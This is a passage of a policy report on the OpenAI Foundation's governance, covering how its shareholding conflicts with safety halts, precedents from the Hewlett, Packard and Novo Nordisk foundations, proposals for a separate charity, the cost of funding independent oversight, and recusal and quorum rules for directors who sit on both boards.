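An independent committee could decide when to sell the OpenAI Foundation's shares without involving OpenAI's managers. But the Foundation would still get richer whenever the share price rose, so its board would have as much incentive as before to avoid a safety halt. Giving the shares to a separate charity would remove most of that incentive, and could take effect years before a scheduled sale was complete. The Foundation would then need its own money to pay for oversight, but even a large expert staff would cost only a few per cent of what the shares are worth.

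### From a board committee to a second charity

The table ranks four arrangements from weakest to strongest separation. In all four, the Foundation keeps its Class N stock and its safety committee, the SSC.

| Arrangement | Who decides about the shares | Who gains when the price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Investment committee of the board | Some of the Foundation's directors | The Foundation |
| Outside committee with binding authority | People with no ties to OpenAI | The Foundation |
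| Holding company | The holding company's directors | The Foundation |
| Separate charity | The new charity's directors | The new charity |

Many large charities use the weakest arrangement. Under the Hewlett Foundation's *Investment Committee Charter* (2018), for example, a permanent committee of the board oversees the investments and proposes an overall objective for the full board to approve. This is reasonable for a charity with a diversified portfolio, but at the OpenAI Foundation, most of the directors who could serve on such a committee also sit on the company's board.

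The OpenAI Foundation doesn't seem to have investment staff or an investment committee. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* announced its first senior staff, including a chief financial officer and a director of operations, but mentioned no chief investment officer or investment committee. A few months later the Foundation advertised more than 20 jobs, and none of those it listed was for managing investments. It may have a committee that it hasn't announced.

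Inside Philanthropy describes one director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, as the board's finance and investing expert. He founded Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm now owned by BlackRock that has joined Microsoft in a fund for AI data centres. He knows a great deal about large investments but would be an awkward choice to lead a committee meant to be independent of OpenAI.

### The Hewlett Foundation's stock committee

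The Hewlett Foundation once had a much more independent committee. William Hewlett, who co-founded the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP), wanted the charity to diversify but keep a significant stake in HP. In 1998 the foundation gave all decisions about its HP shares, including how to vote them, to a committee that excluded his family and HP's employees and directors.

In September 2001 HP agreed to buy Compaq, a rival computer maker. HP's share price fell 18.7% on the news, according to *Hewlett v. Hewlett-Packard Company* (Chandler, 2002), a court opinion from the lawsuit that followed. William Hewlett's son Walter sat on HP's board and chaired the foundation. He announced in November that he opposed the merger and campaigned against it until shareholders voted in March 2002.

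Walter Hewlett had no say in how the Hewlett Foundation voted. The committee's four members were a co-founder of a cable television company, a property investor, a retired newspaper executive and a former chief investment officer of the Rockefeller Foundation. Two of them also sat on the Hewlett Foundation's board. They asked the foundation's chief investment officer, Laurance Hoagland, to analyse the merger and considered the views of outside professionals on both sides.

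According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Independent Stock Committee Statement* (2002), the committee's "sole concern was one of value", meaning whether HP's merger with Compaq would make the foundation's HP shares worth more or less. The committee concluded that HP was paying far too much for Compaq and taking on more risk. Six days before the shareholders' meeting, it made its final decision to vote against the merger.

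The committee's decision also influenced a larger block of shares. A family trust held about 3.75% of HP and would pass its shares, or the money from selling them, to the foundation over time. Walter Hewlett, one of its two trustees, explained in CRN's *HP/Compaq Merger Analysis by Friedman Fleischer and Lowe* that the trust's lawyers had told the trustees they could vote as they wished but should seriously consider the committee's decision. The trustees hired an investment firm to do its own analysis, then voted the same way as the committee.

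HP's managers attacked the foundation anyway, with a double-page advertisement implying that it was selling HP shares to profit from a price rise for which Walter Hewlett had taken credit. The foundation's president, Paul Brest, replied that the committee had been running the sales since 1998 and that HP had known about the current programme since March 2001 (Hewlett Foundation, 2002). HP itself had bought about two-thirds of the shares the foundation sold between May and December 2001.

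Brest had a good answer because the sales programme began before the dispute. The OpenAI Foundation couldn't give the same answer if it started selling during an argument over a halt. But HP's purchases also suggest a risk. If OpenAI became the main buyer of the Foundation's shares, it could pressure the Foundation, which oversees it, by threatening to stop buying.

HP's shareholders narrowly approved the merger. Walter Hewlett went to court, partly over the votes of Deutsche Bank's asset-management business. A committee there had done its own review and voted against the merger. On the morning of the meeting, HP's managers spoke to the bank by telephone, and it switched as many as 17 million votes to support the deal. Hewlett alleged that the bank feared losing HP's business. Chandler called the allegations "particularly troubling" and let the case go to trial, but he ruled for HP at the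 end of April (Olavsrud 2002, *Hewlett Loses Bid to Thwart HP/Compaq*). The SEC later fined the asset-management business $750,000 for not telling its clients about the conflict of interest.

### The Packard Foundation's choice

The Packard Foundation, which HP's other co-founder, David Packard, had set up, owned 10.4% of HP. It had no separate committee for the vote, so its full board of 12 trustees decided. Seven of them had a family or career tie to HP: three daughters of Packard, two of the daughters' husbands, and HP's former chief executive and former chief operating officer (Bergstein 2001, *Packard Foundation stays out of Compaq- HP battle over deal*). The board voted unanimously against the merger, but the foundation declined to campaign.

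Both foundations reached the same decision, so the case doesn't show that an independent committee votes differently from a board full of insiders. Hewlett's arrangement made it easier to rebut accusations of bias, but that benefit alone wouldn't justify a new layer of governance.

The foundations differed much more in how many HP shares they kept. HP made up about 19% of the Hewlett Foundation's assets at the end of 2001, according to Hoagland's letter in Barron's, *Where Charity Begins* (2002). Packard still had most of its money in HP a year later, after the shares had fallen by 74%. The Daily Record (2003) reported that Packard had cut its grants by two-thirds and might dismiss half of its 160 staff. Its chief financial officer said any diversification would take a long time and "we have not started yet".

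Most of that fall came before HP announced the merger, so voting well could not have prevented it. The Hewlett committee deserves only part of the credit for diversification, because the foundation began diversifying more than a decade before the committee existed. The committee carried out a policy the founder wanted. A committee told only to maximise value might have kept every share, and the OpenAI Foundation's committee might do the same.

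### What would make a committee independent

An outside committee for the OpenAI Foundation would need authority that the board can't take back during a dispute. Under Delaware law, a committee that exercises a board's powers must generally consist of directors. A charity can hire an outside investment manager, but its board must keep reviewing the manager's work and can usually dismiss the manager. The Foundation could give outsiders firmer authority by writing their powers into its certificate of incorporation.

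To keep the board from choosing its friends, an outside body, such as a panel of people who have run university endowments, could draw up a list from which the board appoints members. Each member could serve a single six-year term, and the board could remove a member only for misconduct and after telling the state attorneys general. Members should have no investments in OpenAI, its competitors or its main suppliers, and should receive a fixed fee.

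The committee's written mandate should specify how many shares it must sell and by when. The committee could choose between small daily sales and a public offering, but it could not keep the shares because it liked OpenAI's prospects. The mandate should also specify what happens if OpenAI offers to buy the shares itself.

OpenAI should depart from the Hewlett model on voting. The Foundation's 22% makes it harder for other shareholders to remove a company director. Without the Foundation's votes, a removal needs the support of about 85% of the other shares. If a committee that cared only about the shares' value voted the 22% in favour, 57% would be enough. A committee like Hewlett's could therefore help remove a company director for being too cautious. The Foundation's board should keep the votes on directors, and the committee should decide only about sales and investments.

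The committee would also need its own bankers and lawyers, with a budget that the board can't cut in response to advice it dislikes. The banks that manage OpenAI's stock-market listing would be a poor choice, since they would want to keep the company as a client.

A barrier between the investment committee and the SSC should work in both directions. The investment committee should not tell the SSC how it expects a delay to affect the share price. It could give the rest of the Foundation a yearly sum for grants, based on the average value of the investments over several years, so that the Foundation can plan the next year's grants without forecasts about OpenAI. No one should serve on both committees or work for both.

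The SSC should not tell the investment committee about worrying test results. The SEC's Rule 10b5-1, which allows pre-set trading plans, also protects an organisation that keeps inside information from the people who trade for it. The Foundation would have to show that those people didn't know the information and that it had reasonable policies to keep it from them. This protection would be useful to the Foundation because its safety committee nearly always knows something investors don't, but it would be hard to rely on while the Foundation has a small staff and the same directors receive reports from both committees.

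The barrier can't hide the share price, which every member of the SSC will be able to look up once OpenAI lists. If a halt cut the price by 5% at the November 2026 valuation, the Foundation would lose $13.8 billion whether its directors, a committee of outsiders or a computer program decided when to sell. Directors who never discuss the investments might think about them less often, which is a modest benefit, but they would still know that their charity's future grants depend on OpenAI.

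### Novo Nordisk's holding company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark separates investment management from grantmaking more formally. It owns all of Novo Holdings, a company with its own board and investment staff. Novo Holdings holds the foundation's shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which represent about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes, and manages a large portfolio of other investments. The foundation concentrates on grants.

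A holding company is a good way to employ professional investors, and the OpenAI Foundation may need something like it if it has hundreds of billions of dollars to reinvest. But a holding company's profits still belong to its owner. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its Novo Nordisk shares through a holding company, and when the share price collapsed, the foundation pressed for rapid changes to Novo Nordisk's board. The board's chair and six other independent directors left in 2025, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company.

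Sørensen may well have been right to intervene, since the company was losing ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly. His foundation also had no conflict between safety and profit like OpenAI's. But the episode shows that a charity's leaders can remain just as concerned about the value of its shares after putting them in a separate company.

### The proposals for a separate charity

OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control would have required it to pay for the control and other rights that the nonprofit gave up. In a December 2024 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, Public Citizen asked that at least $30 billion go to a new charity with no ties to OpenAI and that the states dissolve the old nonprofit.

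Public Citizen based much of its case on what happened in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but pressure from the company's side brought him back within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Public Citizen argued that the new board could not be trusted to bargain with the company over a fair price. Altman was on both sides of the negotiation, and the group thought his recusal would not help because the other directors were too close to him.

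In the letter, Public Citizen also called it "untenable" for the nonprofit to own a large block of OpenAI shares. A $30 billion stake was then a fifth of the company's value and would probably have made the nonprofit its largest shareholder. Public Citizen expected OpenAI to limit voting and resale, and did not trust the old board to negotiate those limits in the charity's interest. The same concern applies to a sale timetable, because OpenAI would prefer its largest charitable shareholder to sell slowly.

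The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a Latino civic group, led the April 2025 petition, which was modeled on the health-insurer conversions. It asked California's attorney general to halt OpenAI's conversion until independent charities had received the full value of the nonprofit's assets, which the petitioners accused the nonprofit of failing to protect. They estimated that value at up to $300 billion, equal to investors' recent valuation of the whole company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), the petition was a formal step that obliged the attorney general to respond.

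The petitioners did not object to OpenAI becoming a for-profit company. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that he wanted the process to account for the assets and end with an independent charity. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the board intended to strengthen the existing nonprofit: "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work."

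By September 2025 OpenAI had agreed that the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth at least $100 billion. Public Citizen again asked the states to dissolve the nonprofit and give both the shares and the controlling interest to new charities. If the states refused, the group wanted at least the shares to go elsewhere. It feared that a nonprofit under the company's influence would use its grants to promote OpenAI's interests, as many corporate foundations do for their companies.

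Public Citizen's fallback request comes closest to insulation because the OpenAI Foundation would still oversee the company but would have no shares to protect. If one new charity instead received both the shares and the control, its directors might be more independent than OpenAI's, but a halt would cost their charity just as much. Public Citizen made the fallback request because it distrusted the nonprofit as a grant-maker, though the effect on safety decisions may be the better reason.

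The fallback would not cure any deference to OpenAI, however, because it would leave oversight with the directors whom Public Citizen trusted least.

### How a transfer would compare with a sale

The Foundation could still give its ordinary shares and its warrant to a new charity while keeping the Class N stock and the SSC's contractual rights. Giving away only the warrant, as previously proposed, would deal with the incentive to gamble, but the ordinary shares create the larger part of the conflict.

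Giving the shares to a new charity could end the Foundation's exposure in a day, whereas the five-year sale timetable would leave more than two-thirds of it in place after two years. A gift also puts no shares on the market, so the Foundation wouldn't have to find buyers or accept a discount for large sales. Charitable work would still benefit if OpenAI's value rose another fivefold, and the new charity could diversify at its own pace. It would have no access to the SSC's findings, so it would have less trouble with insider-trading law than the Foundation.

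The new charity would get most of its income from investments, so the tax authorities might eventually class it as a private foundation. With shares worth $275 billion, it would then have to spend nearly $14 billion a year under the 5% payout rule, and it might have to sell shares in a falling market to do so.

OpenAI would have to stay out of choosing the new charity's directors. If the Foundation's board appointed them, Altman and his colleagues could choose people who shared their views, and could expect favours in return. A court or the attorneys general could approve the first directors, who would then choose their own successors.

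### The case for one charity

OpenAI plans for a single charity to oversee the company and give away the money. Taylor argues that the business and the charity serve one mission, which would be a reason to keep them together. The Foundation's directors might also make better grants because they oversee the company. A director who knows what an unreleased model can do in a biology laboratory, for example, has a good idea of which pandemic defences the world will need.

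That advantage is probably small. The SSC's members can't freely share confidential test results with the Foundation's grant officers, and if they could, the barrier around the SSC would be weaker. OpenAI could brief several charities and government agencies about future risks, as AI companies already do to some extent, even if the overseer didn't own a fifth of the company.

The danger that the two charities would come into conflict is more serious. The new charity's directors would owe loyalty to its own beneficiaries, perhaps people with Alzheimer's disease. If the SSC halted a model, they might lobby publicly against the halt, and they would be much more sympathetic critics than Microsoft. They could also vote the charity's 22% stake to remove company directors, which would have the same effect as a value-minded committee doing so.

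Before giving the shares away, the Foundation could reduce that danger by reserving a permanent right to vote them whenever shareholders try to remove a director. The new charity would vote them on everything else. The Foundation would have no financial interest in the votes it kept. Investors might object because the Foundation would always use the largest block of shares to support its own appointees, but it already does.

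Nothing can stop a well-informed charity from complaining about a halt. It might be useful for someone to argue that people are dying because of a halt, as long as that person isn't also deciding whether to halt. At present the same board has to weigh the danger of a model against the research its own charity could lose.

With two charities, a halt could still reduce funding for medical research, and the Foundation's directors might reasonably care about that. But the loss would no longer fall on the Foundation itself, which would not have to cancel programmes or dismiss staff because of it.

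### What independent oversight would cost

A Foundation without shares would have to pay its safety staff in some other way. If the new charity gave it a grant every year, the people who profited from OpenAI's shares could cut the Foundation's budget after a halt they disliked. If OpenAI paid, the company would be funding its own overseer. The Foundation should therefore keep its own permanent endowment, invested outside AI.

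The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*, a job advertisement from 2026, gives a salary range of $220,000 to $300,000. People who can examine the most advanced models would cost much more, because AI companies compete for them. The table therefore assumes $750,000 a person for a small office, which is twice the top of that range plus 25% for benefits and office costs, and $1 million a person for a large one. It also assumes that an endowment can pay out 4% a year indefinitely.

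| | Small office | Large office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 150 |
| Staff costs per year | $30 million | $150 million |
| Computing, outside tests and lawyers per year | $20 million | $100 million |
| Total budget per year | $50 million | $250 million |
| Endowment needed | $1.25 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Endowment as a share of a $275 billion stake | 0.5% | 2.3% |

The large office would need less than 4% of the Foundation's assets, even at the $167 billion reported in the 2025 tax filing. The staff numbers are guesses, but they are not tiny. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, between the budgets of the two offices. Computing is the least certain cost. An overseer would need far more than $100 million to repeat OpenAI's largest experiments itself, but it could require the company to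 run them and let the overseer's staff watch.

The cost of expert staff is a weak argument against a second charity. If the share price fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose 11 times the small office's endowment. By selling shares at the pace of the five-year timetable, about $170 million a day, it could raise the $1.25 billion in eight trading days.

Tax could be a bigger problem than cost. If the Foundation gave away everything except the small endowment and received the whole $50 million a year as interest and dividends, it would need $25 million a year of public support to keep the public share of its income above one-third, or about $5.6 million to keep it above 10%. If it failed both tests, it could become a private foundation and have to give up much of the Class N stock. Grants from other publicly supported charities would count as public support, so a few outside funders could prevent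 this, as long as the new charity wasn't the main funder.

The Foundation could create the oversight endowment now, whatever it later decides about the rest of the shares. It has been hiring this year, according to Slashdot's extract from the New York Times report, but nothing public suggests that any of the new staff work for the SSC. An endowment that pays only for the committee's experts, and that the board can't redirect to grants, would give the SSC people who can identify a dangerous model.

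## When should directors stand aside?

Recusal, or standing aside from a decision, is a good remedy for the conflicts of interest created by Sam Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. But it can't remove the pressure that comes from the OpenAI Foundation's shares, because the directors who still vote have a duty to protect the same endowment. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so if all nine stood aside, only two would be left to decide.

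### From disclosure to leaving the room

Recusal begins with disclosure. Directors report their investments, jobs and family ties, usually once a year and again when a decision affects one of them. Someone then decides whether the interest amounts to a conflict. A director with a conflict should leave before the discussion starts and not vote, because colleagues speak less freely about a deal in front of someone who would profit from it.

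Disclosure alone can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the incentive, and the guessers didn't correct enough for the exaggeration.

Disclosure failed at OpenAI in 2023. The directors who asked Altman to resign knew little about his investments and couldn't tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted in a letter to him. After he returned, the new board assigned an audit committee to review conflicts, but OpenAI published no details. The House committee asked for a briefing and for every conflict policy since 2015.

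OpenAI maintains that it has dealt with the problem. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit had strengthened its conflict policy after 2023, and that Microsoft's nonvoting board observer stayed out of any part of a meeting that could create a conflict. OpenAI reported on its 2024 tax return that directors disclose their interests every year and that the nonprofit regularly enforces the policy.

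A good recusal policy can still fail if the wrong people decide who has a conflict. Under the California Attorney General's MOU, the company's board judges whether its own directors are independent. Not For Private Gain warned that the board might take too narrow a view of the relationships that could bias a director. It would be safer for directors with no ties to the company to decide, with advice from the Foundation's own lawyer.

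### The voting rule of 2019

OpenAI once had a much simpler test. When it set up its for-profit partnership in March 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time (OpenAI, 2019). Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors and employees.

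The board had eight members then. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the partnership. If only those three directors held stakes, the other five would have decided every question of this kind.

The rule was easy to apply because nobody had to judge whether a director's stake was large enough to matter. But it seems to have had a gap. OpenAI's investors included the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, one of the other five directors. Hoffman could own nothing in OpenAI himself and still want his charity's investment to do well. OpenAI's own nonprofit had the same kind of interest, since it would receive all the profits above the investors' caps.

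The 2025 restructuring replaced the partnership with a company that has ordinary shares. The MOU requires a majority of independent directors and "robust" conflict policies, but it has no equivalent rule that automatically bars directors who own OpenAI shares from voting. The duty to put the mission first now covers only safety and security, whereas the 2019 rule covered any decision in which investors' wishes might differ from what the mission required.

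OpenAI's stock-market listing could make the old rule important again. Listed American companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares. If OpenAI does so, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors could own stock in the company they oversee. The Foundation could avoid this by paying its directors itself, in cash, and forbidding them to accept shares. According to OpenAI's tax return, the charity paid its outside directors nothing in 2024, while related companies paid Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann $140,000 each.

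### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

The 2019 rule would not have covered the interests that critics complain about most, because these are in companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign report from October 2026, describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the MOU. It reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own part of Cerebras.

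Russell reported in spring 2026, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had called these holdings "evidence of self-dealing" and asked California's attorney general to investigate. A stake in a supplier doesn't make the contract bad. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and Cerebras may have made the best offer. It is unclear whether Altman and D'Angelo stayed out of the decision, or whether anyone without a stake compared the alternatives.

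The fusion company Helion is a bigger worry, because Altman reportedly proposed the deal himself. He had invested $375 million in the company in 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal report that the House Oversight Committee quoted, he suggested that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times Helion's previous valuation. Some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the idea because they feared their comments might end up in court.

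The *OpenAI Report Card* values Altman's stake in Helion at about $1.7 billion. If that figure reflects Helion's value before the proposed deal, OpenAI's $500 million would have added more than $8 billion to his fortune on paper. The report also estimates, citing a court filing from Elon Musk's lawsuit, that Altman has over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

OpenAI says it has a process for such cases. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had recused himself from talks about OpenAI buying electricity from Helion, and Taylor said that Altman had been open about his investments. But leaving a negotiation isn't enough if the same person can put the next deal on the agenda. A recusal rule should also stop executives from proposing deals with companies they own, or asking their staff to study such deals.

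Taylor has a possible conflict too. He chairs both boards and runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner. As chair he strongly influences what the directors discuss, so another director should set the agenda when Sierra's interests are at stake.

Stakes in suppliers can matter for safety as well. A long halt could reduce OpenAI's need for chips, and so hurt a director who owns shares in a chip company. D'Angelo was a member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024. If he is still a member, he should sell his Cerebras shares or stay out of any decision that could greatly change how much computing OpenAI buys. Selling would be better, because the committee needs its members to take part in these decisions.

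### Nine directors with two jobs

In early November 2026, OpenAI listed 11 directors of the Foundation. Nine were also directors of the company ("dual directors"): Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano.

Christiano joined on 9 September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and now advises the US government office that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the SSC. In his government job, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. This very broad recusal deprives the government of a leading expert's help with such tests. The Foundation did not disclose in its announcement whether he still has a financial interest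 in OpenAI from his time there.

His appointment gave the Foundation a second director with no seat on the company's board, but nine directors still sat on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum the MOU required. The Foundation could instead have asked one of the nine to leave the company's board, which would have left eight on both.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and directors who attend the company's meetings do know more about what it is doing. But they could learn this without a vote on its board. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and the MOU entitles him to all the information the board regularly receives. The other Foundation directors could have the same arrangement.

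Delaware's courts have long been strict about people who serve two companies with different interests. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the conglomerate Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two directors of both companies used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. UOP's other directors never saw it and accepted $21. Delaware's Supreme Court found the deal unfair and held that dual directors owe undivided loyalty to each company. It suggested that a committee of UOP's outside directors should have negotiated with Signal.

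By this standard, OpenAI's dual directors should stand aside whenever the Foundation and the company negotiate with each other. The two might negotiate over exchanging the warrant for ordinary shares, or over the staff and technology that the company must give the Foundation free of charge. If they can't agree about staff and technology, the MOU lets the Foundation's board decide, but nine of the board's 11 members also owe loyalty to the company that would have to provide these resources.

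Dual directors should also stand aside when the Foundation decides whether to keep them on the company's board. At present the nine vote on each other's paid positions. They can safely vote on most grants, such as one to a hospital, but not on a grant for research that might expose problems with ChatGPT.

The MOU requires dual directors to take annual training on their duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers, which is an odd choice because the training should cover when to vote against the company's wishes.

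### What can two directors decide?

If many directors recuse themselves, the board may lack a quorum, the number of directors who must attend before it can act. The Foundation's original bylaws, which California has on file with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), set the quorum at a majority of the directors in office, which would be six on a board of 11. Those bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, so the Foundation has since amended them, and its current rules may differ.

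Kolter and Christiano would not have a quorum if they met alone under the original rules. Directors with a conflict count towards the quorum, so four of the nine could attend without voting. But those four would then hear the whole discussion, which a proper recusal should prevent.

Having four dual directors attend would not always be enough either. The board normally acts by a majority of those present, so with six directors present a proposal needs four votes, and Kolter and Christiano have two between them. The bylaws make an exception for contracts in which a director has an interest, which a majority of the directors without a conflict can approve, however few they are. The exception probably wouldn't cover removing a company director, because that isn't a contract. The board can also act without a meeting, but only if every director agrees in writing, including those who should be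 standing aside.

A committee is the easiest way around the quorum problem. Delaware law lets a board give most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, and the original bylaws also allowed this. The Foundation could create a permanent conflicts committee with authority over all the Foundation's dealings with the company, including appointments to the company's board. The committee's members could meet without the other directors.

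Delaware made such committees more important in March 2025, when it rewrote section 144 of its corporation law. This section, which seems to also apply to nonprofits, protects directors from certain lawsuits over decisions in which some of them had an interest. If most directors have a conflict, the protection now generally requires approval or a recommendation from a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested. Without that approval or recommendation, the directors may have to show that the decision was fair. Companies can also ask their disinterested shareholders to approve a deal, but the Foundation has no shareholders. Under its original bylaws, its only members were its directors, so a member vote would involve the same people.

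Before Christiano joined, the Foundation had too few directors without a seat on the company's board to form a committee of two. Now it has exactly two, Christiano and Kolter, which is enough as long as neither has another conflict. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the safety of AI systems. If the committee had to decide whether OpenAI should hire Gray Swan, he would have to stand aside, leaving only Christiano. The committee would also be reduced to one member if either director fell ill.

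California's rule for charities is stricter. Section 5233 of its Corporations Code covers contracts in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. Unless the attorney general or a court approves the contract, the charity should be able to show that the contract was fair and for the charity's benefit, and that the charity could not reasonably have got a better deal. A majority of all the directors in office must also approve the contract, not counting the votes of interested directors. If nine of 11 directors stood aside, the remaining two could not provide the six votes needed.

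According to Russell, EyesOnOpenAI argued that OpenAI had to follow this procedure for the Cerebras contract. One obstacle to that argument is that section 5233 was written for charities formed in California, and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. Another is that the company, rather than the charity, presumably signed the contract. OpenAI would still do well to adopt the procedure voluntarily. If only Altman and D'Angelo had to stand aside, nine directors would remain, and getting six votes from them should be easy.

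The table shows what each rule would require if all nine dual directors had a conflict.

| Rule | Requirement on a board of 11 | Could Kolter and Christiano meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum in the original bylaws | Six directors present | No |
| Ordinary vote in the original bylaws | Four votes if six are present | No |
| Contract approval in the original bylaws | Most of the directors without a conflict | Yes, once there is a quorum |
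| Delaware's section 144 since 2025 | A committee of at least two disinterested directors | Yes, if both qualify |
| California's section 5233 | Six votes from directors without an interest | No |

The Foundation could solve the problem by asking four of its nine dual directors to give up their seats on the company's board. Six of its 11 directors would then serve only the Foundation, enough for a quorum by themselves. If the Foundation added new directors instead, it would need to appoint eight, for a board of 19, before those serving only the Foundation outnumbered the nine dual directors.

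The SSC would be easier to change. When Altman left it in September 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all four are still on it, Christiano is the fifth, and if just one member resigned from the company's board, a majority of the committee would have no seat on that board. But the original bylaws let a majority of the Foundation's directors choose its committees' members. Unless that has changed, the nine could replace committee members they disliked, so the Foundation's certificate of incorporation should protect a conflicts committee.

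### The rule that only the mission counts

For safety decisions, the attorneys general relied on the requirement that directors consider only the mission, rather than on recusal. A dual director can therefore vote on whether to release a model but must not consider the company's profits when doing so.

The mission-only rule changes what directors may consider, but they and the Foundation still stand to gain as much as before. It is also much harder to check than recusal, because minutes can record whether Altman left the room but not whether a director who voted for a release was thinking of the patients it might help or of the share price.

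The mission is also broad enough to support almost any honest decision. On its 2024 tax return, OpenAI described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Earlier returns described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A director could cite the newer wording to justify a halt, because a dangerous model might hurt people, or a release, because a delay keeps a useful product from them. Not For Private Gain proposes that directors interpret the mission through OpenAI's charter, which includes long-term safety among its principles. That would give them a clearer standard, though they would still have to judge how much risk to accept.

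Someone must also decide which questions are about safety. A launch date, the testing budget or the number of security engineers can look like an ordinary business matter, and if the company treats it as one, its directors are allowed to consider profits. The SSC should make the final decision when people disagree about whether a question concerns safety, since it has a reason to notice when a budget cut would make a model more dangerous.

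Written reasons would make the mission-only rule easier to enforce. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require records, written at the time, of how the SSC reached important decisions. The charity already documents its committees' meetings, according to its 2024 return, but minutes often record little more than who attended and what they decided. A useful record would contain the test results, the alternatives the committee considered, the harms and benefits it expected, and any dissent. The members would sign it before OpenAI announced the decision.

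A director who wanted to protect the share price could still write a respectable argument about the mission, but it would be harder to do so consistently for years. If the SSC accepted weaker evidence of safety just before a stock-market listing than it had six months earlier, an attorney general with both records could ask why. The records could remain confidential as long as disclosing them would help hackers or competitors.

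### Why nobody can recuse the Foundation

Suppose all nine dual directors stand aside, leaving Kolter and Christiano to decide whether to halt OpenAI's most profitable model. Assume also that neither has an investment the decision could affect. At the November 2026 valuation, a 5% fall in the share price would still cost the Foundation $13.8 billion. Both men have a duty to look after its assets, and so would anyone who replaced them.

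Delaware's definition of a conflict doesn't cover this kind of institutional conflict. Under the 2025 version of section 144, a "material interest" is a benefit that would probably impair a director's judgement, but the definition excludes benefits that go to the corporation itself. The exclusion makes sense for most organisations, because their directors should want them to prosper. At the Foundation, it means the endowment alone gives no director a legal reason to stand aside.

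The US Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute about federal judges' pay in which every federal judge had a financial interest. It applied the "rule of necessity", which lets judges with an interest hear a case if disqualifying them all would leave nobody to hear it. The justices could decide the case, but they still had a stake in the result. The Foundation's directors are in much the same position, except that the Foundation can sell its shares or give them away.

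Until it does, outside advisers could help a little. The original bylaws allowed advisory committees of non-directors, which could only make recommendations. A panel of experts with no duty to the endowment could advise the SSC on each major release, and the SSC could explain in its written reasons why it had rejected any advice. The directors would still decide, but they would find it harder to overlook a danger just because avoiding it would be expensive.

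### Evidence from Danish foundations

The law professor Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied whether foundations oversee companies better when the two have separate leadership. Their paper *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) covers 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They scored each company on "managerial distance", which combines several signs of how separate the foundation's leaders are from the company's, such as whether different people sit on the two boards. Companies with more distance tended to perform better financially.

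This is evidence against OpenAI's claim that separate boards would fragment its governance. If separation usually caused confusion, the Danish companies with more separation should have done worse. It doesn't prove that separation improves results, because successful companies may be more likely to set up separate boards.

Hansmann and Thomsen measured economic performance, so their findings can't show whether separate boards make products safer. A foundation might raise a company's profits by replacing a weak chief executive or stopping a wasteful investment. But if it halted a profitable model to protect the public, that would count as worse performance by their measure, at least in the short run.

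Their explanation for the result is a little worrying for OpenAI. They suggest that distance from the managers helps a foundation's directors behave like owners, who judge a company objectively by its results. More separation at OpenAI would probably make the Foundation's directors less loyal to Altman. But if the Foundation kept all its shares, those directors might also watch the share price more closely and be more reluctant to approve a halt that lowered it.

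## What did the attorneys general require, and what could they still require?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained firm promises about who controls OpenAI and who can stop a dangerous release, but nothing that would make the OpenAI Foundation less dependent on the company's share price. They could still seek such a measure, and California has unusual leverage while OpenAI prepares to list its shares and fights a state lawsuit.

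### Why state officials could set conditions

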